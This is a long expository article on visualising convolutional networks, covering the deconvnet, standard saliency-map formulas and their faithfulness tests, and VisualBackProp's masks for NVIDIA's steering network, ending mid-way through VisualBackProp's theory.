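# Visualising deep networks: deconvnets, VisualBackProp and the sanity checks for saliency maps

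## What pictures of a network are meant to show

A convolutional neural network (CNN) is a program that classifies images by a rule it acquired from labelled examples. The rule consists of millions of numbers, and a person can learn almost nothing by reading them. For more than a decade, researchers have instead tried to understand networks by turning their internal activity into pictures. Some show the patterns that activate one part of a network. Others are heat maps laid over a photograph, meant to mark the pixels that mattered for the answer. Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus's deconvnet, which projects a single internal activation back onto the pixels, was an early and influential example. VisualBackProp, which draws heat maps for networks that steer cars, came a few years later. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues found that some popular heat maps hardly change when everything the network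 has learned is destroyed. Their result raised the question of which pictures show something about the network and which mostly show the photograph.

### From pixels to a class score

A digital image is a grid of numbers, with one brightness value per pixel, or three if the image is in colour. A CNN passes that grid through a chain of layers.

The first layer holds filters, which are small grids of weights, often 3 × 3, that slide over the image. At each position, the network multiplies every weight by the pixel beneath it and adds up the products. For example, a 3 × 3 filter might have −1 down its left column, 0 down the middle and 1 down the right. Over a patch that is dark (0) on the left and bright (1) on the right, the sum is 3. Over an evenly lit patch it is 0, and over a patch that is bright on the left and dark on the right it is −3. This filter therefore detects vertical edges whose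 bright side is on the right. The sums from all positions, laid out as a grid, make up a feature map, which shows roughly where in the image the filter's pattern occurs. Training sets the weights, starting from random values and adjusting them in small steps until the network's outputs come closer to the labels.

Next, the ReLU, the function max(x, 0), leaves the 3 unchanged and turns the −3 into 0. Without a nonlinear step like this between layers, the whole stack would reduce to one weighted sum of the pixels. Max pooling then shrinks each feature map by keeping only the largest value in every small block, typically 2 × 2. The next layer of filters runs over all the pooled maps together, so it can combine edges into corners or textures, and later layers build on those. A unit deep in the network (one cell of one feature map) therefore depends on a large region of the image and responds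 to a pattern that nobody specified.

After the last convolutional layer come fully connected layers, in which every unit takes a weighted sum of all the values in the layer before. The final layer has one unit per class, and that unit's value is the class score. The network's answer is the class with the highest score. Leaving out max pooling, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, write the whole chain as one nested formula:

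f(x) = Wᵐ φ(Wᵐ⁻¹ φ(… φ(W¹x + b¹) …) + bᵐ⁻¹) + bᵐ

Here x is the image as a list of numbers, W contains a layer's weights, b contains the constants it adds, and φ is the ReLU or a similar function. Convolution fits the formula because sliding a filter over an image amounts to a matrix multiplication once the pixels are rearranged into columns.

Most of the pictures discussed below start from the gradient of this formula. The gradient of a class score with respect to a pixel is the rate at which the score changes when that pixel alone changes by a tiny amount. If brightening a pixel by 0.01 raises the score by 0.02, the gradient there is 2; if brightening it lowers the score, the gradient is negative. Backpropagation, the procedure used in training to work out how to adjust the weights, also computes the gradient for every pixel in a single pass from the score back to the image. The gradient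 measures only the effect of tiny changes, which can differ from the effect of removing the pixel altogether.

### Why having every weight is not enough

Implementation transparency means knowing how a trained network's weights and operations turn an input into an output, beyond knowing its training procedure or behaviour. The term has no settled definition, and the nearest official usage is weaker. Hamon, Junklewitz and Sanchez (2020), in *Robustness and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, distinguish three levels of transparency. "Implementation" means knowing the sequence of operations and the values of the weights, as anyone who downloads an open-source model normally can. "Specifications" covers the task, the training data and the training procedure. "Interpretability" means understanding the underlying mechanisms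 and the reason behind an output, and they wrote that current systems generally lack it. Implementation transparency in the fuller sense requires understanding how the weights and operations produce the output, which Hamon and colleagues class as interpretability.

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) calls a model simulatable if a person could work through every calculation from the input and parameters in reasonable time, and decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. His third term, algorithmic transparency, applies to the training procedure and concerns, for example, whether one can prove that it will settle on a unique solution. Saliency maps (images that score each pixel by its supposed importance to the output) fit none of these categories. Lipton groups them with post-hoc interpretations, which may be useful without revealing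 how the model works.

Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, divides transparency differently. Functional transparency is knowledge of which algorithm a system carries out, structural transparency is knowledge of how the code realises that algorithm, and run transparency is knowledge of what happened on a particular machine with particular data. In Creel's discussion of neural networks, someone with the weights and an image can follow every neuron's response through to the classification, so the realisation in code is visible, at least in smaller networks. But they still cannot tell why the network classified the image correctly or how much each neuron contributed, so they lack functional transparency. Implementation transparency is closest to Lipton's decomposability. In Creel's terms, it combines functional and structural transparency, because it requires knowing both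 the learned algorithm and how these particular weights carry it out.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call the trace of a network's computation on a given input its "straightforward explanation". The trace lists every multiplication and sum from the pixels to the score. It is complete and correct, and is a formal proof that the input gives the output, but it is nearly worthless to a reader because it is too long to follow and doesn't explain what any of the numbers are for. A single layer of 64 filters, each 3 × 3 and spanning three colours, needs about 87 million multiplications to cover an image of 224 × 224 pixels. A person doing one a second without stopping would take a little under three years.

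*What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) notes that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that students understand those lines well enough. After training, the complete set of weights and operations is also available. Yet Lillicrap and Kording knew nobody who could explain how the network tells a cat from a dog, except by pointing to those weights. On this view, what is missing is a compressed description. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) sets a modest standard, that a description of how a network works should be shorter than a list of all its weights and activity values. It says that a satisfying description may not exist for every trained network, but that some such compression is reasonable to expect. Pictures are one attempt at this compression. A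 heat map replaces millions of intermediate values with one image, which may leave out part of what the network does or show something it doesn't do.

### Two different questions

Visualisation methods are used to answer two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is what pattern makes a given unit or feature map strongly active. Feature visualisation shows that pattern as a picture, made either by projecting the activation back from real photographs, as the deconvnet does, or by synthesising an image from scratch. For example, *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* describes several units in GoogLeNet, an image classifier from Google, that seem to detect floppy ears, each responding to a slightly different droopiness, length and surrounding context.

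The other question is which pixels in a given image mattered for the network's output, which a saliency map is meant to show. The Alignment Forum's *Transparency and interpretability* page similarly distinguishes studying how a network performs its task from finding which pixels led a model to output "horse".

A picture of a floppy-ear detector does not show whether that detector contributed to the score for "beagle" on a particular photograph. A heat map that highlights the beagle's ear shows a location, but not whether the network used the ear's outline, its colour or the texture of the fur. A heat map also concerns only one input, so a claim about the whole network needs many of them. Creel raises a similar objection to accounts on which a person understands a program after stepping through the path from one input to its output, because that path may be easy to follow only by luck.

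"Mattered" is also ambiguous. Wang and colleagues point out that a map assigns one score to each of d input values while the network supplies a single prediction to explain, so infinitely many sets of scores would add up correctly, and a method needs some way to choose among them. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude that every method relies on assumptions that fix what importance means, such as what the absence of a pixel looks like.

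### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reflects what the model computes, and plausible to the degree that it looks right to a person. Wang and colleagues recall a well-known case, described by Ribeiro and colleagues, in which a classifier told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. A heat map that explained one of its "wolf" classifications by highlighting the animal's muzzle and eyes would be plausible, since a person would look there, but unfaithful. A faithful map would highlight the snow, although this would look like a malfunction of the method.

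A picture of a network is more likely to mislead viewers who already have an idea of how the network should work. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* warns that someone who already knows the right answer may credit a method with finding it, when their prior knowledge supplied part of it. This can easily happen with photographs of dogs, because viewers already know where the dog is.

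Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish a weaker and a stronger form of faithfulness. An explanation has behavioural faithfulness if it produces the same outputs as the model, and explanatory faithfulness if its steps also match the model's activations layer by layer. A saliency map has no steps, so at best it accurately shows how strongly the output depends on each pixel. This is useful but falls well short of implementation transparency.

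### The standard maps and their formulas

Below, f is the score of one class, x is the image and xᵢ is one of its input values. Unless noted otherwise, the formulas come from Sarpong and Commey's survey.

The plain gradient map scores each input by the slope of the class score:

gᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ

Many implementations drop the sign. According to Wang and colleagues, Simonyan and colleagues reduced each pixel of a colour image to one number by taking the largest absolute value among its red, green and blue channels.

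Gradient times input multiplies that slope by the input itself:

xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

A two-pixel "network" shows the difference between the gradient and gradient times input. Let f = 3x₁ − 2x₂, and take the point x₁ = 1, x₂ = 4, where f = 3 − 8 = −5. The gradient is (3, −2) at every point, so by absolute size it ranks the first pixel higher. Gradient times input is (3, −8), which ranks the second pixel higher. Both rankings are correct, because the gradient measures how sensitive the score is to a small change in each pixel, while the product measures how much each pixel contributes to the current score. The contributions add up to the score of −5 because f is linear and has no constant term, and this isn't guaranteed for other functions.

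With curved functions both can go badly wrong. Sarpong and Commey use f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x) at x = 1. Going from 0 to 1 has lifted the output by about 0.993, but the curve has flattened out by then and the gradient is only about 0.034. Both maps would score the input as nearly irrelevant. Integrated gradients repairs this by choosing a baseline x′ (often a black image) and averaging the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the image:

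(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the curved example it recovers the full 0.993. In general its scores sum to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. But the scores depend on the choice of baseline. For the linear function above, a baseline of (0, 0) gives (3, −8) again, while a baseline of (1, 1) gives (0, −6), because the first pixel equals its baseline value. With a black baseline, every black pixel in a photograph scores zero, however much the network relies on it.

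SmoothGrad adds random noise ε to the image many times and averages the resulting gradient maps, which removes much of their speckle:

average over ε of |∂f(x + ε)/∂xᵢ|

The average is the exact gradient of a smoothed version of the network, but Sarpong and Commey note that taking the absolute value produces a map that is no longer the gradient of any smoothed model.

Grad-CAM works with the feature maps Aₖ of the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. It weights each map by the average gradient of the class score over that map's Z positions, adds the weighted maps up, and keeps the positive part:

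ReLU(Σₖ αₖAₖ), where αₖ = (1/Z) Σ ∂f/∂Aₖ(u,v), summed over all positions (u,v)

Suppose Grad-CAM gives two feature maps weights of 0.5 and −0.25. A cell where the maps hold 4 and 2 gets 0.5 × 4 − 0.25 × 2 = 1.5. A cell where they hold 0 and 6 gets −1.5, which the ReLU turns into 0. The resulting grid is coarse, and enlarging it to the size of the photograph produces the soft blobs typical of Grad-CAM.

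Guided backpropagation changes the rule for going backwards through a ReLU. Let z be the value that entered the ReLU on the way forward and R the signal that arrives from the layer above on the way back. By the account of Wang and colleagues, the method passes on

R if z > 0 and R > 0, and otherwise 0

At a ReLU, the ordinary gradient checks only whether the forward input z is positive, the deconvnet checks only whether the backward signal R is positive, and guided backpropagation checks both. So where z is positive and R is −2, the ordinary gradient passes back −2 and guided backpropagation passes back zero. Guided backpropagation produces crisp maps, but it cannot show evidence against a class and no longer computes the gradient of the score.

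Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the two pictures together, pixel by pixel:

guided backpropagation map × enlarged Grad-CAM map

The Grad-CAM factor supplies the region for the class and the guided backpropagation factor supplies the fine lines within it.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) treats the class score as a fixed quantity of "relevance" and hands it back layer by layer, giving each unit i a share in proportion to what it fed into each unit j above it. In its basic form the rule is

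Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₕ zₕⱼ) Rⱼ, where zᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ

Here wᵢⱼ is the weight between units i and j, and h runs over all the units that feed j. In the linear example the shares are 3 and −8, the same as gradient times input. A common variant of LRP, which adds a small constant to keep the denominator away from zero, also reduces to gradient times input in ReLU networks without bias terms.

Implementation invariance requires that two networks with identical outputs for every input receive identical maps, whatever their weights. The gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients all have this property, since they depend only on how the score varies with the image. Researchers usually count it as a merit, and for many purposes it is, but it limits what these maps can contribute to implementation transparency. If two networks behave the same but work differently inside, a map that is identical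 for both cannot reveal which workings are present. Guided backpropagation lacks the property, and Grad-CAM's maps depend on the chosen layer, so both methods draw on the network's internals, but separate evidence is needed to establish whether their maps show anything true about those internals.

### How researchers judge the pictures

The oldest test is to look at a map and judge whether it makes sense, but alone this measures only plausibility. Scoring the overlap between a heat map and a hand-drawn box around the object has the same weakness, because, as Sarpong and Commey point out, a map can match the box perfectly while the model relies on something outside it.

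In an intervention test, an experimenter covers or blurs the pixels that a map ranks highest and records how far the class score falls. A photograph with a grey patch in it may resemble nothing in the training data, so the score can fall because the image is strange as well as because evidence is missing. Randomisation tests keep the image unchanged but destroy what the network has learned, by scrambling its weights or training it on shuffled labels. If the map stays the same, it was not explaining what the network had learned, but a map that changes has only passed a necessary test and may still mislead. Mathematical analysis can sometimes show why a map must stay the same for whole families of networks, as long as the assumptions of the proof fit the networks in use.

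Saliency maps are easier to judge when the right answer is known, so some experimenters plant a shortcut in the training data. They confirm that the trained model uses the shortcut, then check whether the map marks it. Sarpong and Commey describe a version by Bastings and colleagues for text classifiers, in which the shortcut consists of particular words. It is unclear how far success on planted shortcuts carries over to networks trained without them.

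Experiments with people test whether the pictures help them predict what a network will do or catch its mistakes, and clinical studies test how well heat maps work on real medical scans. Sarpong and Commey's survey describes studies of actual use as often the most relevant to decisions, but rare, expensive and low in statistical power. Numerical measures are cheaper, but according to the same survey, Tomsett and colleagues found that several popular measures of faithfulness correlate only weakly, and that the method ranked highest by one measure often comes last on another.

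## Looking inside a trained network with Zeiler and Fergus's deconvnet

A filter in the first layer of a CNN can be displayed as a tiny image because its weights line up with the red, green and blue values of a patch of pixels. The weights of a fourth-layer filter line up with the feature maps of the third layer, so displaying them shows nothing recognisable. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) used a deconvnet to visualise the deeper layers too. It takes one activation from any convolutional layer and works backwards to the pixels to show what pattern in the photograph produced it. Most of their evidence about what the layers had learned came from looking at these pictures and describing what they saw.

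Zeiler and colleagues introduced deconvnets in 2011 as networks that learn features from unlabelled images. In the 2013 work, the deconvnet reuses the weights of a trained CNN and runs the CNN's operations in reverse, without any training of its own.

That CNN resembles AlexNet, the network with which Krizhevsky and colleagues won the 2012 ImageNet image classification competition. It has five convolutional layers followed by fully connected ones, with max pooling after layers 1, 2 and 5. Zeiler and Fergus trained it on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, which took about 12 days on one graphics card.

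### From one activation back to the pixels

The CNN first processes a photograph in an ordinary forward pass, while the program records which position in each pooling block held the largest value. Zeiler and Fergus call these records switches. The experimenter then picks one activation, for example the largest value in one feature map of layer 4, and sets every other activation in that layer to zero. The deconvnet then unpools, rectifies and filters, layer by layer, until it reaches the pixels. It skips the unpooling where the CNN has no pooling.

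Max pooling discards most of the values in a feature map, so nothing can reverse it exactly. The switches allow an approximation. Suppose a 4 × 4 feature map is divided into four 2 × 2 blocks, and pooling keeps the largest value of each:

```
feature map          pooled map

1  0 | 2  5            3  5
3  1 | 0  1            6  4
-----+-----
0  0 | 4  2
6  2 | 1  3
```

The largest value in the top-left block is the 3 in the lower left corner, so that block's switch records "lower left". The other switches record "upper right" for the 5, "lower left" for the 6 and "upper left" for the 4.

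On the way back, the deconvnet arrives at this pooling step with a 2 × 2 grid of signals from the layer above. Unpooling moves each signal to the position in its switch and, as Qin, Yu and colleagues (2018), in *How Convolutional Neural Networks See the World*, explain, fills the remaining cells with zeros. Rectifying then applies the ReLU, which removes the −1:

```
signal from above    after unpooling       after rectifying

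 2    -1              0    0    0   -1      0    0    0    0
 0.5   3              2    0    0    0      2    0    0    0
                      0    0    3    0      0    0    3    0
                      0.5  0    0    0      0.5  0    0    0
```

The original values 3, 5, 6 and 4 do not reappear, because this step uses only the positions from the photograph. If a different photograph had the first block's largest value in the upper left corner, the 2 would land one row higher. Zeiler and Fergus's network uses 3 × 3 pooling blocks that start every two cells, so neighbouring blocks overlap, but the method works the same way.

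The reverse path includes a ReLU because the CNN's feature maps are never negative after their ReLU, and Zeiler and Fergus wanted each reconstructed map to be non-negative too.

Filtering uses the CNN's own weights in transposed form. Every value that remains in the map paints a copy of its filter onto the layer below, multiplied by that value, and overlapping copies add up. Take the vertical-edge filter described earlier, whose columns hold −1, 0 and 1. A value of 3 paints a column of −3, a column of 0 and a column of 3, which looks like an edge with its bright side on the right. (Programmers get the same result by flipping the filter vertically and horizontally and sliding it over the map.)

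Hadji and Wildes (2018) point out in *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* that the transposed filter is not guaranteed to undo the convolution. The edge filter gives 1.5 both for a patch that brightens from 0 to 0.5 and for one that brightens from 0.5 to 1. The deconvnet produces the same edge from that 1.5 in both cases, so it recovers the filter's pattern but loses the patch's overall brightness.

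The procedure is almost the same as computing a gradient. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) showed that the deconvnet's filtering and unpooling match what backpropagation does at those layers. The only difference is the ReLU rule described earlier, which depends on the backward signal in the deconvnet and on the forward input in the gradient. Zeiler and Fergus mention in a footnote to the 2014 conference version of their paper that they also tried the gradient's rule and found the pictures much less clear. They therefore chose their rule at least partly by how the pictures looked, which is a test of plausibility.

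Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) note in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* that the deconvnet discards negative signals and doesn't rescale the rest from layer to layer, so a few large values can dominate the final picture. When the deconvnet starts from a class score, no formula relates a pixel's brightness to that score. LRP's pixel values, by contrast, add up to a fixed total.

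### What Zeiler and Fergus saw in each layer

Zeiler and Fergus took a random selection of feature maps in layers 2 to 5 and found each map's nine strongest activations across the validation set, 50,000 photographs that the network had not trained on. They projected each activation back to pixels separately and printed the results beside the matching patches of the photographs. Nine examples are more informative than one because they show what can change in the image while the map still responds strongly. For example, if the nine patches show dogs facing different ways, the map's response does not depend on the direction a dog faces.

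In layer 2, Zeiler and Fergus saw corners and other combinations of edges and colours. The maps in layer 3 responded to textures, such as mesh patterns, and to printed text. Those in layer 4 were more class-specific, with one responding to dogs' faces and another to birds' legs. In layer 5 they found whole objects in widely varying poses, including keyboards and dogs. The projections also exaggerated the parts that help to tell classes apart, such as the eyes and noses of dogs.

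Qin and colleagues later applied the deconvnet to CaffeNet, a replication of AlexNet, and described a similar progression from small edges and corners to nearly entire objects. This makes it less likely that the pattern was peculiar to one trained network. But they showed only two units per layer. They also used the same method as Zeiler and Fergus, so any distortion the deconvnet introduces would affect both studies.

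A viewer can learn more from the projections than from the photographs alone, as one feature map in layer 5 shows. The nine patches that activated it most seemed to have little in common. Their projections showed the grass in the background and left out the objects in front of it. Someone looking only at the patches would probably have searched for a resemblance among the foreground objects and found none.

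A map that responds to background grass is also a possible warning, like the snow behind the wolves. If the network relied on that map to recognise sheep, for example, it might fail on a sheep indoors. The picture shows only what activates the map, so we can't tell from it whether the network relies on the map in this way.

People named these maps "dog face" and "grass" after looking at nine pictures of each. Hadji and Wildes consider this subjectivity a major limitation of visualisation, because the person interpreting the pictures is typically also the author of the method. Zeiler and Fergus did not report how many layer 4 maps responded to a single kind of object, or whether independent viewers would have chosen the same names. Their account of the layers describes the published examples well, but they did not measure how well it fits the rest of the network.

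### How the features changed during training

Zeiler and Fergus also followed a random selection of feature maps through training. They made pictures after 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 64 epochs, where an epoch is one pass through the training images. At each point they found each map's strongest activation across the training set and projected it back to the pixels.

The lower layers settled within a few epochs, but the upper layers developed only after 40 to 50 epochs, so Zeiler and Fergus concluded that a network should train until it has fully converged. This order makes sense because an upper-layer filter combines the maps below it and cannot settle while those maps are still changing.

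However, the pictures are an imperfect record of this process. A sequence jumps suddenly when a different photograph starts to activate the map most strongly. The new picture then differs from the old one because both the weights and the photograph have changed. Projecting the same photograph at every stage would have separated the two causes. The error on held-out photographs is also a more direct guide to when to stop training, and Zeiler and Fergus used it to decide when to reduce the size of the training steps.

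### Finding a fault in AlexNet

The most concrete result concerned the design of AlexNet. Its first layer had filters of 11 × 11 pixels and a stride of 4, so each filter moved four pixels at a time. When Zeiler and Fergus displayed these filters, they found many very fine patterns and many very coarse ones, but few of intermediate size. The deconvnet pictures of layer 2 showed another fault, aliasing, which they attributed to the large stride.

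Aliasing occurs when samples are too far apart to capture a fine pattern, so it appears as a coarser pattern that isn't really there. If stripes repeat every 5 pixels, a filter that moves 4 pixels at a time samples them at positions 0, 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20, which fall at points 0, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 of the stripes' cycle. The responses move backwards through the cycle and repeat only every 20 pixels, as if the stripes were four times as wide. A stride of 2 gives at least two samples per cycle, which is enough to represent the stripes correctly.

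Zeiler and Fergus therefore reduced the filters to 7 × 7 and the stride to 2. The new first-layer filters were more distinct and fewer were "dead", which Qin and colleagues describe as plain grey with no pattern. The aliasing in the layer 2 pictures disappeared.

The classification errors also fell. The table gives them as percentages for single networks on the ImageNet 2012 validation set. Top-1 error is the percentage of photographs for which the network's first choice is wrong, and top-5 error is the percentage for which the correct class is not among its five best guesses.

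| Network | Top-1 error | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, as Krizhevsky and colleagues reported it | 40.7 | 18.2 |
| AlexNet, as Zeiler and Fergus replicated it | 40.5 | 18.1 |
| Zeiler and Fergus's revised network | 38.4 | 16.5 |
| Revised network with more feature maps in layers 3 to 5 | 37.5 | 16.0 |

The fairest comparison is with the replication, because the same people trained both networks. The top-5 error fell by 1.6 percentage points, or about 800 of the 50,000 photographs. Combining several networks lowered the errors further. On the separate test set, five copies of AlexNet had a top-5 error of 16.4%, against 15.3% for five copies of the revised network. Zeiler and Fergus's best combination, of six networks, reached 14.8%. Clarifai soon improved on this, winning the 2013 competition with an error of 11.7%, according to *Some Improvements on Deep Convolutional Neural Network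 Based Image Classification* (2013).

It is harder to say how much credit the pictures deserve. The best evidence in their favour is the aliasing, which Zeiler and Fergus saw in the layer 2 pictures and traced to a known property of the network. When they changed that property, the aliasing went away, so the layer 2 pictures must have reflected something about how the network sampled the image.

Zeiler and Fergus made the other half of the diagnosis without the deconvnet, because the missing intermediate patterns were visible in the first-layer filters, which can be displayed directly. They also made another repair without it. When they noticed during training that a few first-layer filters were dominating the rest, they began to scale down any filter whose weights grew too large.

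The fall in error also does not measure the effect of the two repairs alone. Krizhevsky and colleagues had split AlexNet across two graphics cards, which left out some of the connections in layers 3 to 5. The revised network restored those connections and also used a stride of 2 in the second layer. The paper's tables include no network in which only the filter size or only the first stride changed. *Return of the Devil in the Details* (2014) used a similar design and chose the larger stride in layer 2 to reduce computing time, so a change in such a network need not be based on a visualisation.

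A smaller first stride might have improved accuracy regardless of what the pictures showed. *OverFeat* (2013), another network modelled on AlexNet, also used a stride of 2 in its first layer, for the general reason that a larger stride is faster but less accurate. The revised first layer also needs some 60% more multiplications for the same number of filters, because halving the stride roughly quadruples the number of positions, while a 7 × 7 filter has about 40% as many weights as an 11 × 11 one. The last row of the table shows that adding feature maps to the middle layers brought another half a point, but Zeiler and Fergus did not link that change to anything in the pictures.

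The episode is good evidence that pictures can help an engineer find a fault, provided that a separate measurement then confirms the repair. It is much weaker evidence that the pictures are faithful in general, because a misleading picture can suggest a change that happens to work. The diagnosis also concerned only the first two layers, where the patterns are simple, so it doesn't show that the layer 5 pictures of dogs and keyboards are faithful.

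### The limits of inspection

Zeiler and Fergus chose the feature maps at random, which guards against showing only the maps that are easy to interpret. But for each map they showed only the strongest activations. A layer 5 map has 13 × 13 positions, so it produces about 8.5 million values over 50,000 photographs, and the reader sees nine of them. A map whose nine strongest activations all come from dogs' faces may also respond a little less strongly to teddy bears or round dark spots, and later layers receive those weaker responses too. The nine pictures also leave out any dogs' faces that failed to activate the map. To justify calling the map a "dog face detector", one would need to examine photographs from its whole range of activation, including those that leave it at zero.

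Zeiler and Fergus also acknowledge that the method shows only one activation at a time, not the joint activity of a layer. After its final pooling, layer 5 passes 6 × 6 × 256 = 9,216 values to the fully connected layers, and a class score depends on all of them together. The effect of a map that seems to detect fur may depend on whether a map that seems to detect grass is also active, which separate pictures of the two maps cannot show.

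The projection also hides the steps between the layers. The signal passes from layer 4 through many maps in layers 3, 2 and 1, and the final picture adds up all their contributions. A viewer who sees a dog's face therefore cannot tell which textures and edges the network combined to detect it, or by what rule. Because the reverse path deletes negative signals, patterns that would have suppressed the activation do not appear in the picture either. These are serious gaps for implementation transparency, because the deconvnet can suggest what a part of the network responds to but does not explain how the weights produce that response.

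A subtler problem is that the switches carry some of the photograph's outlines into the reconstruction. In the first layer alone, the forward pass records 96 × 55 × 55 = 290,400 switches for each photograph. First-layer maps respond strongly along edges, so the positions of their largest values tend to follow the outlines of whatever the photograph contains, and the deconvnet puts its signals back at those positions. Zeiler and Fergus acknowledged that a reconstruction therefore resembles a small piece of the original photograph, with its structures weighted by how much they contributed to the activation. Viewers need to know how much of the reconstruction comes from that weighting and how much from the photograph.

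Samek and colleagues found that, apart from the starting activation, only the switches seem to bring information about the particular photograph into the procedure. They conclude that in a network without pooling, the deconvnet would show average features rather than explain one image.

Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) had trained such a network in *Striving for Simplicity*, and they used it to test the deconvnet without switches. The method produced a clear pattern for each filter in the first three layers, but no sharp, recognisable structure in higher layers. They then replaced the network's strides with 2 × 2 max pooling, which provided switches, and compared the pictures made with and without them. The deconvnet depended on the switches, whereas guided backpropagation, which they introduced in the same paper, worked equally well either way. They warned that the deconvnet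 may have been at a disadvantage because they had added the pooling only after training. But guided backpropagation also gave cleaner pictures on CaffeNet, which had used max pooling from the start.

Springenberg and colleagues propose an explanation for the failure without switches. A unit that responds to dogs in any pose has no single image that it responds to most strongly, so a method that is not tied to a particular photograph has no definite pattern to draw. On this view the switches are legitimate, because they select one of the many patterns to which the unit responds. The picture then shows how the unit responded to that photograph, but Springenberg and colleagues say it does not directly visualise what the unit has learned.

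The grass map is a useful test of how far the switches can explain the pictures. The switches carry the outlines of the foreground objects as well as those of the grass, so they alone cannot explain a picture that shows the grass but not the objects. Such a difference between the patch and its projection is better evidence about the network than a projection that simply looks like the dog in the photograph. Some doubt remains, because grass has many edges and Hadji and Wildes observe that deconvnet pictures tend to emphasise edges.

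In a study that Hadji and Wildes describe, researchers replaced a feature map's strong response with random noise and sent the noise back through the deconvnet. The resulting pictures were similar to those from the real response, so inspecting the pictures alone would not have revealed the problem. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (2018) later offered a mathematical account in which max pooling makes the deconvnet partly recover its input image. Zeiler and Fergus had not relied on inspection alone. They also covered parts of photographs, including matching parts of dogs' faces, and measured how the network's activity changed.

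## VisualBackProp and the masks it draws for self-driving networks

A deconvnet picture shows one activation at a time, which suits offline study of a network. Engineers at the chip maker NVIDIA needed a faster method for PilotNet, their network for steering a test car. They wanted one picture for every camera frame, drawn while the car was moving, showing which parts of the road scene influenced each steering decision.

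PilotNet learned from recordings of human drivers. Each training example paired an image from a front-facing camera with the driver's steering command, expressed as 1/r, where r is the car's turning radius. Its engineers did not write rules about lane markings or parked cars into it. Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning*, say they wanted to see what the network had learned so that they could improve a system that still needed human intervention, and build trust that it was using the right cues. A network that keeps to its lane may be following the markings or a row of bushes that usually runs beside them, and observers can't tell which from its steering until it reaches a road without bushes.

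Bojarski, Firner and colleagues (2016) describe their tool, VisualBackProp, as a debugging aid for use during training and on the road. They required it to need less computation than the forward pass. In the test car, it ran on the onboard computer, and a monitor displayed the highlighted regions under the camera image.

### From feature maps to a mask

VisualBackProp reuses the activations from the forward pass. After each ReLU, it averages the layer's feature maps position by position into a single map. Starting with the deepest convolutional layer, it enlarges the averaged map to the size of the previous layer's map and multiplies the two position by position. It then enlarges the product and multiplies it by the map from the layer before that, repeating this until it reaches the input. Finally, it rescales the result to the range from 0 to 1 to produce the mask, which the engineers laid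 over the camera image.

The enlarging step is a deconvolution with the same filter size and stride as the layer in question, but with every weight set to 1 and every bias to 0. A one-dimensional strip shows what it does. Suppose the deepest layer has filters three cells wide and a stride of 2:

```
deepest average map                  1     3
enlarged                          1  1  4  3  3
average map of the layer before   0  2  1  2  0
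product                           0  2  4  6  0
```

As in the deconvnet, overlapping copies add up, which gives the 4 in the middle. If the strip ended here, rescaling would turn the product into 0, 0.33, 0.67, 1 and 0. A region has to be active in every layer to appear bright. The two outer cells are dark because the deeper layer was active there but the shallower layer was not.

Bojarski and colleagues chose this design because they expected deep feature maps to contain little information irrelevant to the output, but at low resolution, while shallow maps have fine detail and a lot of irrelevant information. For example, the deepest average map in NetSVF, one of the two steering networks in the VisualBackProp paper, is a single row of 17 numbers, each covering the full height of the image. That row can separate left from right but not road from sky, so all the vertical detail in the mask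 comes from shallower layers.

Unlike the deconvnet, VisualBackProp doesn't use the learned filters on the way back, so the weights affect the mask only through the activations they produced on the way forward. The method therefore needs very little computation. NetSVF's last convolutional layer applies 128 filters to 128 feature maps, whereas the matching step of VisualBackProp applies one filter to one map and needs 1/16,384 as many multiplications.

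VisualBackProp also ignores the fully connected layers, because its mask starts at the deepest convolutional layer. PilotNet's designers intended the fully connected layers to act as a controller, turning features into a steering command, although they note that training creates no sharp boundary between extracting features and steering. In NetSVF, these layers contain about 85% of the weights. Reversing the sign of the final layer would make the car steer left wherever it should steer right, but the mask would stay the same. Scrambling the fully connected layers, the first step in one common randomisation test, would not change the mask either. In an image classifier, the mask is the same for every class, because the calculation does not use class scores.

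### What the theory proves

Bojarski and colleagues support the method mathematically by treating the forward pass as a flow from the pixels to the neurons of the last convolutional layer. Each connection multiplies the flow by its weight, and each neuron's bias removes some of it. They prefer this approach to gradients because a gradient can be large where the actual contribution is small.

A pixel reaches the last layer by many paths, each passing through one neuron per layer. The pixel's contribution is the sum over all of them:

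φ(X) = γ(X) · Σ over paths P of Π over connections e in P of wₑ · aₑ / (aₑ + bₑ)

Here γ(X) is the value of pixel X, wₑ is the weight of a connection, aₑ is the activation of the neuron it leads into, and bₑ is the amount that this neuron's bias subtracts. (The earlier formula for a whole network added b, so its sign is reversed here.) For an active neuron, a + b is the total weighted input, and a/(a + b) is the fraction left after the bias is subtracted. If a neuron receives 5 and its bias subtracts 2, the activation is 3 and the fraction is 3/5. A connection into that neuron with a weight of 0.5 then contributes a factor of 0.3 to any path that includes it.

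This is a sensible quantity. The basic LRP rule gives the same result when it starts from the activations of the last convolutional layer instead of the class score, because multiplying LRP's proportional shares along a path produces the same product.

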